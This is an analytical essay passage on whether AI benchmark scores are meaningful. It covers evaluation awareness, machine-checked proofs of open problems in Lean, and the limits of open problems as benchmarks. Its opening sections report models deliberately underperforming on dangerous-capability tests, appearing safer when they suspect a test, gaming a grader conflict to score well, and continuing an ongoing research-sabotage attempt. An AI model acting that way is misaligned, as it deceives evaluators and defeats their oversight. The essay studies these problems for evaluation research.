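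A model can also change its behaviour when it suspects that it is being tested. Researchers call this suspicion evaluation awareness. According to O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness*, such a model may underperform on purpose in tests of dangerous abilities, or appear safer and more cooperative than it is. In a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research (2025) reports early figures showing signs of awareness in 1% to 2% of cases for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and in 20.6% for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers reduced a model's awareness and decreased when they raised it. This is the most worrying result, because it suggests that the awareness itself improves the score.

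A model can suspect that it is being tested and still act as it would have otherwise, so the rate of suspicion doesn't measure how many results the suspicion changed. But as that rate rises, there are fewer cases where evaluators can assume the model believed the situation was real.

The effect on a score is simple to work out. If a model suspects a test in a share q of cases, and misbehaves at rate a when it suspects one and at rate b when it doesn't, then

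measured rate = q × a + (1 − q) × b

Suppose, for illustration, that a model misbehaves 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 10% of the time when it doesn't, and that it suspects a test in 96% of test cases. Its measured rate of misbehaviour will be about 1.4%. If it suspects a test in only 5% of its real work, it will misbehave there about 9.6% of the time, seven times as often. More test cases would make the 1.4% estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 9.6%.

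Tests of ability suffer less from this, because trying to impress the grader isn't enough to solve a hard problem. If the verifier is sound and the answer isn't available elsewhere, a correct solution shows that the model could produce it, whatever its reasons. Suspicion can still lead the model to hold back, which lowers its score, or to look for a gap in the verifier. But if the model holds back, a high score understates its ability, and a better verifier can close the gap.

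When evaluators test a model's conduct, they also want to know why it behaves as it does. Nearly any capable model can keep a promise or decline a request, so one instance of good behaviour proves very little. Evaluators want to know what the model will do when nobody is checking, but during a test somebody always is. Even a perfect verifier would not help, since it could only confirm that the model behaved well during the test.

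Evaluators therefore have to treat a good conduct score as weaker evidence than an equally good ability score. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* qualifies its conduct results in a similar way. AISI found no unprompted sabotage of research in any model it tested. When it gave models a sabotage attempt that was already under way, Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 never did. But AISI cautions that its methods are still in development and that growing evaluation awareness is a concern.

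Comparisons like the one Højmark and colleagues made are more informative than a single rate because they show whether a model behaves differently depending on who it believes is marking it. But the same problem can affect these comparisons. In some transcripts, a model recognised that the conflict between grader and user was a test, and sided with the user because it expected that answer to score well.

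## Tests in which the checked result is itself the goal

With an unsolved problem in mathematics, unlike a test of conduct, people can directly check what they want to know. No answer key exists, so none can leak into the training data. If a model writes a complete and correct proof, mathematicians have what they wanted, whatever the developer trained it on. Wei's hexagon puzzle, which illustrates verifier's law, is a small example. The problems that AI systems solved in 2026 are much larger examples, and are the hardest to reconcile with the view that optimisation makes a score meaningless.

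### Checking a proof by machine

Lean is the proof checker most popular with mathematicians, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). Until recently, people had to translate proofs into a proof checker's language by hand. The proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's training because it could not mark them automatically. Faster translation makes many more proofs checkable.

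Lean treats a theorem's statement and its proof separately, and it checks only that the proof establishes the statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, shows how a statement can go wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Someone could easily write this in Lean for "natural numbers", which in Lean include 0. The statement would then be false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so no proof of it could pass the checker.

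A mistake that makes the statement easier is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. The verifier gap therefore remains, but only in the statement and its definitions. People can read these, though their length varies enormously. One of OpenAI's October results, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, has a nine-line statement that uses a definition from Lean's standard library. A proposed statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines that are not in that library.

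The classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry, is harder still to check. The formal statement proved by the company Axiom's system depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena blogger had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully, and considers the proof by far the strongest evidence that they are right. This makes sense for a complete list, because a wrong definition would probably leave a group out and make the theorem false. A proof would be much weaker evidence if a wrong definition could make the theorem easier to prove.

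Running the check can also take a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked the blogger to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the blogger's computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores. Lean has also had a soundness bug, a flaw that could let it accept an invalid proof. For most results, though, an error in the formal statement of the theorem seems the bigger worry.

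### Three results from autumn 2026

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 open problems. About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. Of 290 theorems with code, the Xena blogger counts about 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem. By mid-November, nobody had systematically compared the formal statements with the papers, though the blogger had no reason to expect the comparisons to fail.

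The papers without Lean code needed ordinary checking, and some had mistakes. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that a sign error broke the argument in one paper and the construction that two others had taken from it. None of the three had Lean code. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that 14 more papers needed repairs, which they consider normal for research at this level. Other papers in the release also depend on one another, so one undetected mistake could affect several results.

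The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ attempts, and the hypothesis held that every method takes time that grows exponentially with n. On 26 October, OpenAI released a refutation by its AI, with a machine-checked Lean proof. People still had to judge whether the proof's formal definition of running time matched the usual one. If it had counted unlimited work as a single step, a fast algorithm would have been easy to find and worthless. The result also has support beyond the Lean code. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow described in October how researchers had posted simpler proofs within days, and Anthropic posted its own refutation.

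The record for elliptic curves needs a much simpler check. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ − 2, and mathematicians look for solutions in which x and y are whole numbers or fractions. One solution here is x = 3, y = 5. The straight line that touches the curve at that point meets it again at another solution, x = 129/100, y = 383/1000. The rank is, roughly, the number of independent solutions needed to produce all the rest in this way. Between August and November 2026, as Quanta Magazine reported, AI-assisted searches raised the highest known rank from at least 29 to at least 32. To confirm a rank of at least 32, a program only has to check that 32 solutions satisfy the equation and are independent, however they were found. The record is stated as "at least" because the curve may have more independent solutions that the search missed.

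| Result | What a program can confirm | What people have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's October papers | The proofs written in Lean, for under half of the papers | Whether the Lean statement is the paper's main theorem, and all the papers without code |
| Refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | That the proof establishes the formal statement | Whether the formal definitions of 3-SAT and running time are the usual ones |
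| Elliptic curve of rank at least 32 | That 32 independent points lie on the curve | Very little, except how much the record matters |

### From a true result to an able model

A correct proof establishes that the theorem is true, but not how able the model is in general. Luck can inflate a score on an ordinary benchmark, but when a sound checker verifies the right statement, luck can affect only whether the model finds a proof. A proof found on the 4,000th attempt is as correct as one found on the first. Pass@k also becomes more useful, because a mathematician can use Lean to pick out the one valid proof among a hundred attempts.

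Judging the model's ability, however, also requires knowing how often it failed. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, so the 372 results amount to 9.3%. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 and special cases for another 27%. The claimed full solutions cover about 234 problems, or 6% of those tried. A far weaker model that solved one open problem in a thousand would still produce about four proofs from 4,000 problems. If its developer published only those four, outsiders could easily overestimate the model.

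The choice of problems matters just as much. Leech and colleagues point out that OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%, nearly five times as high. The larger collection may have contained harder problems, so neither figure is a good guide to the model's chances on a problem from somewhere else.

Counting failed attempts also raises the time needed per solution. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. The model needed about 17 attempts for each full solution, which comes to 51 hours if the failed attempts took as long. That is still very little time for a problem that specialists had failed to solve.

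How much people helped is harder to establish. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. But OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results, so outsiders can't see what guidance the other prompts contained. The result on the zeta function did not come from the standard procedure. For an earlier release, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that the model found the arguments and people then used the model to prepare the manuscripts. The elliptic curve searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Anthropic, by contrast, reports that its model found the core algorithm for 3-SAT with no human input.

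None of this makes the October results look like an artefact. They cover most broad areas of mathematics, and only 78 of the 372 are counterexamples, which a model can sometimes find by searching through many cases. The proofs did not exist before, so the model cannot have memorised them and must have carried over methods from other problems or found new ones. This is much better evidence of transfer than a high score on contest questions, but it is limited to mathematics and gives little idea of how the model would do at work that no program can check.

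### Why open problems make poor yardsticks

Epoch AI has tried to turn open problems into a regular benchmark. Its *FrontierMath* announcement explains that when AI solves an open problem, it is hard to know whether the problem was significant and how hard people had tried to solve it. The benchmark therefore uses problems that professional mathematicians tried and failed to solve, and only those whose solutions a program can check. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) adds that mathematicians' opinions determine each problem's significance grade. Models get four attempts at each problem, and a solution that the program accepts counts in the main results only after a mathematician confirms it.

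Such a benchmark can show that something important has happened, but it is a poor way to compare models. Another Epoch AI benchmark has 68 problems that require Lean proofs. Suppose one model solves five of them and another solves eight. Their scores are 7.4% and 11.8%, but the difference of 4.4 points has a standard error of about five points, so it could easily be luck. More attempts per problem would reduce the luck within each problem, but they wouldn't make the 68 problems representative of mathematics.

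Nobody knows the highest achievable score either. Some of the problems may have no proof that people or machines could find, and a solver can't tell those apart from the ones that need another month's work. So a model that levels off at 30% might be close to the highest achievable score or far below it, and evaluators could not say whether the benchmark was saturated in the full sense.

A problem also becomes less useful for testing later models once it has been solved. No solution to any of the 68 was known in August 2026, which rules out contamination for models whose training data ends before then. But people will publish and discuss solutions, and Epoch AI expects these to reach later models' training data. Suppose model A solves 372 of 4,000 problems and model B, a year later, solves 200 of the remaining 3,628. B has the lower success rate but may well be the better model, since A has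 already solved the easier problems. Testing B on the original 372 would not show which model is better, because their solutions may be in B's training data.

For 20 years, people working on formal proof measured progress with a list of 100 theorems to formalise. Xena's *FLT* (2026) notes that Fermat's Last Theorem was the last one left, so Anthropic's proof completed the list. The theorems were well known and already had published proofs, but people wanted formal versions. Those remain useful now that the list can no longer measure progress, whereas a saturated set of contest questions produces nothing of use beyond the scores.

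### Solving problems as a proxy for understanding

Some mathematicians deny that a proof is the real goal. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration signed by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The signatories accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but they object to companies using such problems as a benchmark, because solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding.

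Goodhart's law also applies to solved problems themselves. In the past, solving a famous problem was a reliable sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians would then discuss, simplify and eventually put into textbooks. A company that wants to solve as many problems as possible has less reason to do that work. The medallists complain that rushed announcements leave no time to isolate the new methods or cite earlier work, and fear that the mass production of true-or-false verdicts could "destroy fertile ground". Students also learn by working on problems. A proof checker can't detect these losses, because every theorem would still be true.

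In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), the mathematician M. Levent Doğan agrees that understanding matters more than results, but points out that universities have long judged mathematicians by their lists of publications. On this view, publications were already a target, and AI has only made people much better at hitting it. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that mathematicians routinely use theorems they don't fully understand, and that the proof of the classification of finite simple groups was already too long for any one person to absorb. If so, a verified proof that nobody understands would still be useful to mathematicians.

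Nguyen is right that some of the value doesn't depend on understanding. Many results about the difficulty of other problems assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and anyone relying on them needs to know that it is false. The result on the zeta function removes an unproved assumption from many other theorems. For someone who wants to know whether a statement is true, the check is as reliable as it appears, however much the developer optimised for it.

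The medallists' objection is stronger against counting solved problems to measure progress in mathematics. A thousand verified theorems could bring many new ideas or very few. The early evidence is mixed. Researchers found simpler proofs of the 3-SAT result within days, so understanding followed quickly there. Four other papers in OpenAI's release already cite the zeta result, but the same model wrote them. Stronger evidence would be mathematicians using the new methods on their own problems, but that could take years to observe, and no program could judge it.
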